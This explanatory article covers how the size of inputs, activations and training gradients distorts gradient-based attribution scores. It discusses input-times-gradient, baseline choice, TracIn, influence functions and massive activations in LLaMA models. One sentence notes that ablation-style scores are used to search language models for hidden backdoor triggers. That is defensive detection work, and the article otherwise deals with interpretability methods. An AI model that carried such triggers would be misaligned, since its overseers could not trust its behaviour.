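# How magnitude distorts gradient attribution: large inputs, outlier activations and high-loss training examples

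## What does a gradient attribution score measure, and where does size enter it?

Gradient attribution is a family of methods for explaining the behaviour of neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training goes through many examples, adjusting the parameters slightly each time to reduce the error. The trained network takes an input, such as an image or a passage of text, computes successive layers of intermediate values from it, and produces an output. An attribution method takes one output, called the query, and assigns a number, called an attribution score, to each thing that may have contributed to it.

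Researchers ask three attribution questions: which parts of the input mattered, such as pixels or words; which neurons inside the network mattered; and which training examples made the network behave this way. A neuron is a single intermediate value in the network, and its level on a given input is its activation. Separate research communities have studied these questions, each with its own vocabulary. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that they are one problem applied to different objects. In each case the task is to find a function that scores features, components or training points for a given output. All three communities arrived at much the same techniques: change something and measure the result, take a gradient, or fit a simple linear model.

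The most direct way to measure how much a pixel, neuron or training example affects a network is to change or remove it and measure the result. One can blank out a pixel, or ablate a neuron (replace its activation with zero, its mean or some other value), and run the network again. For a training example, the equivalent is leave-one-out retraining, which trains the whole network again without that example. These methods take a lot of compute because they need an extra run for every pixel or neuron and a full retraining for every example.

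The gradient of a quantity lists its rate of change for each variable, which is how fast the quantity would rise if that variable alone increased a little. One forward and one backward pass through the network yield all these rates at once, which takes less compute than testing each variable separately. Estimating how much something contributed requires multiplying the rate by a distance, and size enters the score through that multiplication.

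### Input features and neurons

Let f(x) be the network's output for an input x with entries x₁, x₂ and so on. A first-order Taylor approximation treats f as a straight-line function around x, with the gradient as its slope. Following that line from x down to an input of all zeros gives

f(x) − f(0) ≈ x₁ × ∂f/∂x₁ + x₂ × ∂f/∂x₂ + …

Each term on the right is the input-times-gradient score of one feature. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that the score equals this first-order term. The method measures each contribution against a reference value called the baseline, which here is the all-zero input.

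*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates the difference between a rate and a contribution with a toy model of capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds almost ten times as much in the second investment as in the first. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, multiplying each amount by its gradient gives $105,000 and $10,000, and the order reverses. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures what the next dollar would add and the product measures how much of the existing capital came from each investment. A method that ignored the size of the investments would get the second measurement wrong.

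The approximation is exact for the toy model because that model is linear. Neural networks are not, so the tangent line is accurate only in a tiny region around the input, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) cautions. Take f(x) = x² at x = 3. The gradient is 6 and the score is 18, while the true change from zero is 9. At x = 30 the score is 1,800 and the true change is 900, so a tenfold larger input makes the error a hundred times larger. The score for a large input can also be too low. If f rises with x up to 1 and then stays flat, an input of 50 has a gradient of zero and a score of zero, although setting it to zero would remove the whole output. The largest inputs are furthest from the baseline, so the linear approximation can be most inaccurate for them. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient at several points between the baseline and the input. According to *The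 Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026), input-times-gradient is the special case with a single step and an all-zero baseline.

The same formula applies to neurons, with an activation h in place of the input value and M as any chosen measure of the output. Ablating the neuron, by setting h to zero, changes M by approximately −h × ∂M/∂h, and *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses this form to search language models for hidden triggers. The score h × ∂M/∂h therefore estimates how much M would fall if the neuron were ablated, which can be checked by experiment.

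How much does the activation's size add to such a forecast? Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, offer a useful measurement from Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters. They scored each neuron by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top next word (strictly, its top token, which may be a fragment of a word), kept the five highest in each layer, and grouped neurons that kept appearing together across prompts. They then tested the groups by ablation. A group accounted for a prompt if, within some set of layers, removing it disrupted the prediction while keeping it and removing nearly all the other neurons preserved the prediction. In a side experiment they swapped the scoring rule and left the rest of the procedure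 alone:

| Scoring rule | Share of prompts accounted for |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardized activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Control with neurons shuffled between groups | 2.91% |

Activation size alone did no better than the shuffled control. Multiplying it by the gradient raised coverage by more than half over the gradient alone. Most of that gain remained when Shilov and colleagues standardized the activations first, so it seems to come mainly from how unusual an activation is for its neuron and less from its raw level.

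A neuron's score also depends on the baseline. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) compares the zero baseline with a counterfactual one, which replaces h with h − h′, where h′ is the same neuron's activation on a contrasting input. The zero baseline needs no second run or stored activations, and the choice of baseline made little difference to that study's findings. The choice should matter much more for massive activations, which are hidden values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size that barely change between inputs.

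### Training examples

Attribution to training data uses a different gradient, that of the loss with respect to the network's parameters. The loss measures how badly the network does on one example. For a language model, it is large when the model gave the actual next word a low probability. The gradient has one entry per parameter, so it can have billions of entries. The training gradient is this vector for a training example, and the query gradient is this vector for the query. Each points in the direction in parameter space along which that example's loss rises fastest.

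TracIn, the method of Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follows from a single step of training. Gradient descent on an example z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the step size. To first order, the loss on the query then changes by the dot product of the query gradient with that movement. (The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results.) So

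fall in query loss ≈ η ∇L(query) · ∇L(z)

Adding this up over every step that used z gives the example's total effect. Since nobody wants to replay a whole training run, the practical version evaluates both gradients at a handful of saved checkpoints, copies of the parameters at various stages of training, and sums over those:

TracIn(z, query) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(query, θₖ) · ∇L(z, θₖ)

Here θₖ stands for the parameters at checkpoint k. A positive score means the example lowered the loss on the query. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss at individual steps. The formula assumes plain gradient descent, and they note that it should change for other optimisers such as Adam.

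Influence functions answer a slightly different question: how would the fully trained model differ if one example had counted for a little more? Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this older idea from statistics to modern machine learning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the derivation in full, and it goes roughly as follows. At the end of ideal training the average loss is at a minimum, so its gradient is zero. Give the example z a small extra weight ε. The minimum shifts by some amount Δ, and at the new minimum the gradient must again be zero. For small ε this condition reads

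HΔ + ε∇L(z) = 0, and so Δ = −ε H⁻¹∇L(z)

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. In plain words, it records how sharply the loss curves in each direction of parameter space. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the shift in directions where the loss curves steeply, because there the other training examples resist the change, and stretches it where the loss is nearly flat. Taking the dot product with the query gradient turns the shift in parameters into a change in the query's loss:

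influence(z, query) = −∇L(query) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

The sign convention is the reverse of TracIn's, so a negative influence means that giving z more weight lowers the query loss. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n for a training set of n examples. Koh and Liang found that the predicted changes closely matched leave-one-out retraining for a logistic regression model on handwritten digits.

The derivation fits large networks poorly because their training rarely stops exactly at a minimum and the Hessian, H, often has no stable inverse. Barez and colleagues report that the plain formula performs poorly in practice for these reasons. The usual fix is to replace H with a better-behaved matrix and add a small constant along its diagonal. H is also hard to compute with because its number of entries is the square of the number of parameters. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes exact influence functions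 as intractable for large language models, but compressing the gradients has now made this kind of attribution possible for models with 70 billion parameters.

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the two formulas approximate the same quantity, the difference between training a finished model a little further with an example and without it. Approximating the training loss with first derivatives only gives the dot product of the two gradients at the final parameters. This score, called Grad-Dot, amounts to TracIn with only the last checkpoint. Keeping second derivatives as well gives the influence function. In the paper's experiments, first-order scores tracked the effect of further training better at first, but deteriorated as training went on. Influence functions were steadier, at a lower level of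 accuracy. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) still uses Grad-Dot and TracIn as standard baselines for language models, along with Grad-Cos, which replaces the dot product with a cosine.

### Length and direction

The contrast between Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos rests on a piece of school geometry. For any two vectors a and b,

a · b = ‖a‖ × ‖b‖ × cos(a, b)

The norm ‖a‖ is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine similarity cos(a, b) depends only on direction. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. A training example can therefore get a high score because its gradient points in the same direction as the query's or because its gradient is long. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about attribution in music-generating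 models.

The effect appears even with two parameters. Suppose training example A has the gradient (0.9, 0.1), training example B has the gradient (3, 10), and two queries have the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | 0.91 | 10.44 |
| Dot product with query (1, 0) | 0.9 | 3 |
| Cosine with query (1, 0) | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Dot product with query (0, 1) | 0.1 | 10 |
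| Cosine with query (0, 1) | 0.11 | 0.96 |

B ranks first for both queries by dot product. For the query (0, 1), it also ranks first by direction, so the result is reasonable. For the query (1, 0), B's gradient points mostly in a different direction, and B outranks the almost perfectly aligned A only because its gradient is more than eleven times as long.

To first order, a training step on B lowers the loss on the query (1, 0) by more than three times as much as a step on A, so the second result is correct for someone who wants to know which example reduced the loss most. It is misleading for someone who wants to know which example bears on this query in particular, as opposed to moving the model in general. A magnitude confound is present when size raises a score for reasons unrelated to the question asked. By this definition, the same score can be confounded for one purpose and sound for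 another, and you can't tell which from the formula alone.

The norm of the query's gradient matters less, because it multiplies every dot product in that query's list by the same number and so cannot change the order. TracIn is a partial exception because it sums over several checkpoints, and those where both gradients have large norms carry more weight. Pruthi and colleagues observe that gradients become small late in training, when the loss flattens. The inverse Hessian does not remove the effect of the norm. It reweights directions, but with the Hessian held fixed, doubling a training gradient still doubles its influence on every query.

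With thousands of queries, a long gradient like B's may rank near the top of nearly every list. Han and colleagues call it global influence when the same few examples rank as most influential for almost every output. Earlier studies attributed this to large gradient norms, but in Han and colleagues' music models the link with norm was mostly weak. An example without a long gradient can also top many lists if the queries' gradients all share a direction and its own gradient lies along it. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) did find that norm was a confound in its reinforcement-learning experiments, where a control that ranked examples by gradient norm alone, ignoring the query, recovered most of the apparent precision of methods aimed at a specific behaviour.

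For training data, then, an obvious remedy is to divide by the gradient norms. Another is relative influence, which divides an example's influence by a measure of how much the example changes the whole model. Neither guarantees that high-scoring examples are relevant. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026), the cosine between gradients followed the format of the answers more than the content of the task.

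Input and neuron scores need different treatment from training-data scores, and Zhang and colleagues caution that the three settings compute gradients for different purposes. A training-data score is a whole dot product, whereas each score xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ is a single term of one. Dividing these terms by the norms of the input and the gradient doesn't change the ranking of features within that input, because every term is divided by the same two numbers. Normalizing each entry by its own absolute value removes too much information, because only the sign is left, and both investments in the capital example would score 1. The corrections for inputs and neurons therefore change the baseline or rescale one layer relative to another. Changing the baseline does not carry over easily to training examples, because a training gradient of zero already means that a step on that example leaves the parameters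 unchanged.

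## Why do input-times-gradient scores follow the input's own values?

An input-times-gradient score multiplies a feature's value by its gradient, so when two features have the same gradient, the larger one ranks higher. A feature whose value is zero scores zero, even if the output is very sensitive to it. Many image formats store black as 0, so if a network recognises a penguin partly by its black back, the pixels there still score zero.

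How closely the whole ranking follows the input depends on which of the two factors varies more. Taking logarithms of absolute values turns the product into a sum:

log |score| = log |input| + log |gradient|

Suppose the inputs and gradients vary independently across features, with variances V(input) and V(gradient) on this log scale. Now swap in a completely unrelated set of gradients with the same variance. The old and new log scores still have a correlation of

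V(input) / (V(input) + V(gradient))

The correlation is 0.5 when the inputs and gradients have equal variance, and 0.75 when the inputs have three times the variance, even though the two sets of gradients are unrelated. Features with a value of exactly zero make the two sets of scores more similar because they score zero in both.

### Units and zero points

An input's score depends on how large the input is, but not on the units used to measure it. Converting a length from metres to millimetres makes the value a thousand times larger and the gradient a thousand times smaller, so their product stays the same. In symbols, if u = cx, then ∂f/∂u = (1/c) × ∂f/∂x, so u × ∂f/∂u = x × ∂f/∂x. This assumes that the network's first weights are adjusted to the new unit so that it still computes the same function. A network trained from scratch on millimetres might learn a different function, in which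 case the scores could differ because the model has changed.

Moving the input's zero point changes the score but not the gradient. If u = x + m, the score becomes (x + m) × ∂f/∂x. Take a model whose output rises by 2 for every degree Celsius. At 20°C the temperature scores 40. A kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius, but the kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so the same temperature is 293.15 K and scores about 586. At 0°C the Celsius score is zero and the kelvin score is about 546.

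The choice of baseline can also reverse a ranking. Let f = 2a + 2b, with a = 10 and b = 1. Measured from zero, a scores 20 and b scores 2, which add up to the output of 22. Now suppose a is always near 10 and averages 9.5, while b averages 0. Measured from those means, a scores 2 × 0.5 = 1 and b scores 2 × 1 = 2, which add up to 3, the difference between this output and the 19 that the means would give. Because the two gradients are equal, the input furthest from its baseline scores highest in each case. Plain input-times-gradient always uses zero as the baseline, and what zero represents depends on how the data was encoded.

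### Two networks that compute the same function

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested this shift in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which the background is 0 and full ink is 1. They then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so the background became −1 and full ink became 0.

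The second network needed no separate training. A first-layer neuron computes w · x + b, where w is its vector of weights and b is a constant called the bias. Adding a shift m to the input adds w · m to this sum, and changing the bias to b − w · m cancels the addition. Everything after the first layer is identical, so the two networks make the same predictions and are both 98.3% accurate.

Their gradient maps were identical too, but their input-times-gradient maps differed. In the original encoding, every background pixel scores zero. In the shifted encoding, a background pixel scores the negative of its gradient, and the fully inked pixels, which form the digit's strokes, score zero.

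The shift can also differ from pixel to pixel, so someone can use it to manipulate the attribution map. Since the gradient g does not depend on the shift m, they can choose a map s for an image x and solve (x + m) × g = s for m, wherever g is not zero. Kindermans and colleagues built one such shift from a hand-drawn cat.

"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" concludes that a reliable method should satisfy "input invariance", meaning that its scores should not change when the input is transformed in a way that doesn't affect the model. A milder reading is that the two maps compare the digit with different things, since an input of all zeros is a blank image for the original network and a solid block of ink for the network that takes shifted inputs. Each map may be a fair first-order answer to its own comparison. In practice this can mislead readers, because a preprocessing step determines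 the comparison and the finished map doesn't show which one was used.

### Randomizing the weights

If the input can dominate the product, a score might look sensible even for a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomized its weights block by block, starting from the output, and recomputed the saliency maps at each of 17 stages. They repeated the test on smaller networks trained on MNIST and on a similar dataset of clothing images.

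The plain gradient maps changed as the weights were randomized. In the input-times-gradient and integrated gradients maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar to the original. But when the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation between the original and new scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

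In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels so that they had no real relation to the inputs. They trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of these labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Again, the signs of the input-times-gradient scores changed, but the shape of the input remained visible. The effect was strongest on MNIST, where the background is zero.

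To isolate the input's effect, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied one ImageNet picture by two different random vectors in place of gradients and compared the products. The products stayed similar even when the vectors differed drastically. The researchers conclude that the input dominates the product, especially when many of the input's values are zero. They suggest that such methods may mostly return the input when gradients look like noise, but they do not say what share of a real score comes from the input. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) notes that this share was not measured. It also attributes the failed tests on images to the multiplier, input minus baseline, which does not depend on the model's parameters.

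Some later accounts overstate the result. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) summarises the two studies as showing that input-times-gradient and integrated gradients remain invariant when the model or the labels are randomized. The absolute scores and the visual impression changed little, but the signs did change, and the sign separates evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. Displaying only absolute values therefore discards the part of the score that responded most to the model. Passing the randomization test doesn't prove much either, because a map of random noise would also change completely with every new set of weights.

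A linear model shows why resemblance to the input is weak evidence that an attribution method is faulty. Adebayo and colleagues observe that when f = w · x has random weights, the gradient map is white noise, while integrated gradients returns a noisy copy of the image. But the output is the sum of the terms wᵢxᵢ, and bright pixels supply most of it, so the noisy copy correctly breaks down the model's output, even though the model is useless.

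### Why a contribution needs the input

A contribution, unlike a gradient, is a share of the output, so it is natural to require that the shares add up. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls this requirement completeness, which means that the scores must sum to f(x) − f(x′), where x is the input and x′ is the baseline. If only one feature matters, its score must equal the change in output between its baseline value and its actual value, which is zero when the two values are the same. The zero score for a zero input, which is awkward in the penguin example, therefore follows from measuring contributions relative to a baseline of zero.

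Input-times-gradient does not generally satisfy completeness. Integrated gradients does, thanks to its averaging along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average over α from 0 to 1 of ∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)

For f(x) = x² at x = 3, the gradient rises steadily from 0 to 6 along the path and averages 3. The score is 3 × 3 = 9, which is the true change, whereas input-times-gradient gave 18. Now take a function that has slope 1 up to x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 50, the gradient is 1 over the first fiftieth of the path and 0 afterwards, so it averages 1/50. The score is 50 × 1/50 = 1, again the true change, whereas input-times-gradient gave 0. In practice, the average is taken over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to approximate it within 5%. They advise checking that the scores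 add up to approximately the true change, and using more points if they don't.

The averaging in integrated gradients is unnecessary for one class of networks. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) shows that if every layer lacks a bias term, and the other operations are of common types such as ReLU (which sets negative values to zero), then doubling the input doubles the output. The gradient is therefore the same all along the line from zero to the input, and input-times-gradient equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Removing the biases reduced accuracy only slightly in the paper's two application domains. It also removes the shifted-digit problem, which depended on a bias to absorb the shift. A network without biases cannot compensate for a new zero point, and an all-zero input always gives an output of zero.

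How much choice is left for other methods that want their scores to add up? Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, impose completeness together with two more conditions. Sensitivity, in their usage, means that a feature the model ignores must always score zero. Linearity means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. They then write a smooth model f as a straight-line approximation around some point x₀ plus a remainder R. By linearity, the scores split in the same way. On the straight-line part, completeness and sensitivity force each score to be slope times distance from the baseline. So every method that meets the three conditions has the form

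scores(x, f) = ∇f(x₀) × (x − x′) + scores(x, R)

with the multiplication done feature by feature. Choosing x₀ = x and x′ = 0 makes the first term input-times-gradient. If the method is also stable, so that a small change in the model produces a limited change in the scores, the size of the second term is at most L × d × M / 2 for inputs between 0 and 1. Here d is the number of features, M is the greatest curvature of f, and L measures how strongly the scores react to changes in the model. A linear model has M = 0, and the scores are then exactly slope times distance.

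The bound is loose for a model that is far from linear, and the factor d also makes it loose for images with many thousands of pixel values. An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how loose it can be. The function f returns the smaller of two inputs, which have values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns the whole change of 1 to the input with value 1, because small changes to the other input have no effect. A method based on Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over the different orders in which features could be switched from baseline to actual values, assigns one half to each input, so neither method favours the larger one.

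The theorem supports the defenders of the input factor, since anyone who accepts its conditions must accept something like that factor in nearly linear models. Taimeskhanov and Garreau instead regard completeness and sensitivity as too restrictive. They suggest that the faults found in input-times-gradient, such as behaving like an edge detector, may carry over to every method that satisfies these conditions. The mathematics does not settle which side is right, because that depends on whether the user wants a breakdown of the output.

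### The reference point in a chaotic system

Image studies rarely have a known right answer to check explanations against. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) used the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations from early weather research. They trained a network to forecast the system's three variables, x, y and z, a short time ahead, which it did almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). Because the equations are known, they could compute the true derivatives of the forecast and compare the network's explanations with them.

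The plain gradients were largest near the centre of the butterfly, where a slight change in x or y can send the system to the other lobe. The input-times-gradient scores for x and y were small there because both variables are close to zero, while the scores for z were large near the top, where z is furthest from zero. These scores would badly mislead a forecaster worried about small measurement errors, because they don't measure sensitivity.

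The zero point is also questionable. In the raw coordinates, the state with all three variables at zero lies off the butterfly, so scores measure departures from a state the system never visits. Standardizing the inputs (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) makes zero the mean state. This changes the comparison considerably for z, which stays positive all along the butterfly. However, the system may not be able to occupy the mean state either.

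Higgs and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.08 to 0.02) between the signed gradients and the signed scores of input-times-gradient and related methods. Ignoring signs raised the correlation to at most 0.35. They then built a reference for each family of methods by putting the true derivatives into that family's formula. Apart from one variant, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. The high correlations show that the network had learned roughly the right derivatives, but they don't show which formula is the right one to use, because each reference uses the formula under test. The low correlations are more informative here because they show that changing the formula or its reference point changed the scores far more than replacing the network with the true equations did.

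Higgs and colleagues recount a climate example in which the scores depend on the baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to predict global mean temperature from a map of temperatures. With a baseline of zero, the scores explained why the network predicted 15.4°C instead of 0°C, and they highlighted the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline, the scores explained why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and they highlighted land and the midlatitude oceans. Both sets of scores are physically sensible, and a reader who did not know the baseline could easily mistake one for the other.

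### Raw gradients, other baselines and standardized inputs

Ranking features by the gradient alone stops the input's value from dominating. The scores then no longer depend on where zero is set, but they again depend on units: the gradient for a length in metres is a thousand times the gradient for the same length in millimetres. This hardly matters for pixels, which share a unit, but it can decide the ranking in a table that mixes ages, incomes and blood pressures.

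Raw gradients can also highlight irrelevant features for reasons unrelated to input size. Shah and colleagues made images with a digit that determined the correct answer in one half and an uninformative fixed pattern in the other, choosing at random whether the digit went in the top or bottom half. The gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both halves, which they explain by saying that the gradient picks up places where the digit appears in other images. The gradients of networks trained to withstand small adversarial changes to the input highlighted only the digit. Not multiplying by the input therefore removes one reason that irrelevant features are highlighted, but it doesn't guarantee that the highlighted features are relevant.

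Changing the baseline keeps the score a contribution and makes the comparison explicit. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output close to zero, such as a black image. They note that random noise would also qualify, but that black may show edges more cleanly. The randomization tests make that advantage doubtful, since some of the clean outline comes from the multiplier. A black baseline also leaves the penguin's back at zero, because integrated gradients still multiplies by the distance from black. A mid-grey baseline would give the back some credit but give none to mid-grey pixels, since any fixed baseline assigns zero to inputs that match it.

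An explicit baseline does not always solve the shift problem. Kindermans and colleagues found that integrated gradients failed their test with a zero baseline but passed with a baseline set to the lowest pixel value in the dataset, because that value shifted with the data. Both baselines failed when they added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant. The algebra suggests that the baseline needs to undergo exactly the same transformation as the data, since m then cancels in (x + m) − (x′ + m) and the scores cannot change. A blank image processed like any other image meets this condition, but a fixed number does not.

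Standardizing an input subtracts its mean and divides by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean changes the input-times-gradient score by moving the baseline to the mean, but has no effect on the raw gradient. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the raw gradient into a rate per standard deviation, which makes features with different units comparable. This division has no effect on input-times-gradient, since it is only a change of unit. In the example f = 2a + 2b, let a have a standard deviation of 0.5 and b a standard deviation of 1. The standardized values are both 1 and the gradients become 1 and 2, so the input-times-gradient scores are 1 and 2, as they were when measured from the means.

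| Score | Changes with the unit? | Changes with the zero point? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | Yes | No |
| Input-times-gradient | No | Yes |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | No | Yes |
| Integrated gradients, baseline transformed with the data | No | No |
| Raw gradient on standardized inputs | No | No |
| Input-times-gradient on standardized inputs | No | No |

The method in the last row, however, gives a feature at its average value a score of zero, even if the model relies on it heavily. Similarly, *a* dropped to second place even though it had supplied 20 of the 22 units of output. These scores are right for explaining why a case is unusual but wrong for explaining what its output is made of. The same choice between the two questions arises for neurons.

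### Word embeddings

A language model converts each token into a vector called an embedding, so the input value is a list of numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a token's input-times-gradient score as the dot product of its embedding with the output's gradient. Other things equal, a longer embedding gives a dot product of larger magnitude, and so a larger score. The method is still used for large models, and *ABLE* (2026) adopts it as the default, partly because it takes so little computation.

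Sundararajan and colleagues thought this advantage was deserved because training tends to give unimportant words small norms, which would make an embedding of all zeros the natural limit of unimportance and a good baseline. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that a vector of zeros might lie close to the embedding of a word with a specific meaning, and prefers the mask token, which some models learn to treat as a stand-in for any missing word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) partly supports this. On sequences of 100 tokens, a model's output was 0.07 when every token was the mask and 1.12 when every token was padding, so the mask was much closer to a neutral input. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) found that the mask worked slightly better than the zero vector in one comparison, and that padding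 and the average embedding worked worst. However, most current chatbots come from models that predict the next token and never see a mask in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that such models have no trained baseline, because they never learned to treat zero vectors or padding as missing information either.

Direct evidence on how far token scores simply follow embedding norms is thin. The nearest measurement comes from Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2024), in *NormXLogit*, who ranked tokens by embedding norm alone, with no gradient and no reference to the prediction. They then removed the top-ranked tokens and recorded how much the model's confidence fell. The results for Llama 2, an open model with seven billion parameters, fine-tuned for each of three tasks, were as follows (a larger fall is better):

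| Ranking | Film review sentiment | Logical entailment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.256 | 0.421 | 0.284 |
| Embedding norm alone | 0.299 | 0.420 | 0.272 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.236 | 0.442 | 0.353 |

On sentiment, the embedding norm did better than input-times-gradient, which did worse than chance. On the other two tasks, the norm was no better than chance. Across the three models and four tasks that Abbasi and colleagues tested, the norm beat input-times-gradient in five of twelve comparisons and lost seven. They attribute its success to the fact that rarer, more informative words tend to have longer embeddings, which fits the view that a long embedding can indicate importance. But they combined the entries of each token's score by absolute value instead of using the signed dot product, and they compared how well the two rankings performed, not how similar they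 were. How often a long embedding raises the rank of an irrelevant token remains an open question.

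## Which activations in a transformer are abnormally large, and what do they do?

In a transformer, each token starts as an embedding vector, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers call these running sums the residual stream. At any layer, it is a grid of numbers with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate (also called a dimension or channel). A massive activation is a single cell whose value is hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, and only a few tokens have one. An outlier dimension is a whole column whose values are unusually large for most tokens.

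### Sizes and positions

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median in its grid. They measured the following magnitudes at one layer of three open models:

| Model | Largest | Second largest | Median | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | First token; first full stop or line break |
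| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | First token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | First token, punctuation, some words such as "and" and "of" |

In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in a grid were massive. They appeared abruptly at layer 2 and stayed almost constant until layer 30 of 32. Their coordinates were the same for every input.

Outlier dimensions are less extreme and more numerous than massive activations. Using an older and fairly loose criterion (magnitudes above 6 for at least 6% of tokens, in at least a quarter of the layers), Sun and colleagues found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of these dimensions carried massive activations. The two are less distinct in some other models. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that coordinate 1423 of Qwen3-235B exceeds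 1,000 at the first token and is also unusually large at most other tokens. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *From Attention to Activation* that the same channels in GPT-2 Medium are outliers at every position and most extreme at the first.

Some recent models have outlier dimensions but no massive activations. Qiu and colleagues give Qwen3-Next, whose largest value was 38.5, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS as examples.

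### Setting massive activations to zero or to their mean

Sun and colleagues tested whether the two LLaMA2 models depend on these values. At the layer where the massive activations first appear, they replaced them with zeros in one condition and with each activation's mean over 100 texts from a separate collection in the other, then ran the rest of the computation as usual. They measured perplexity on three collections of text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token under the model's predictions, so lower is better.

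| Model and intervention | WikiText perplexity | C4 perplexity | PG-19 perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| Set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

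Setting the massive activations to zero severely damaged both models' performance. Random guessing would score about 40% on these tests, since three of them offer two answers and the other two usually offer four. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm. Setting the massive activations to their mean had almost no effect, even though it removed all their variation between inputs. That variation was small relative to their size. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. But 141 is still hundreds of times the standard deviation of a median-sized activation, so someone looking only at absolute changes would have expected removing the variation to matter.

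These models depend on the value being present, but its variation carries very little information about a particular input. A massive activation therefore contributes enormously to the output when measured from zero, but almost nothing when measured from its mean. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in CLIP, an image model. The tests average over many texts, so they could miss a rare input where the variation matters.

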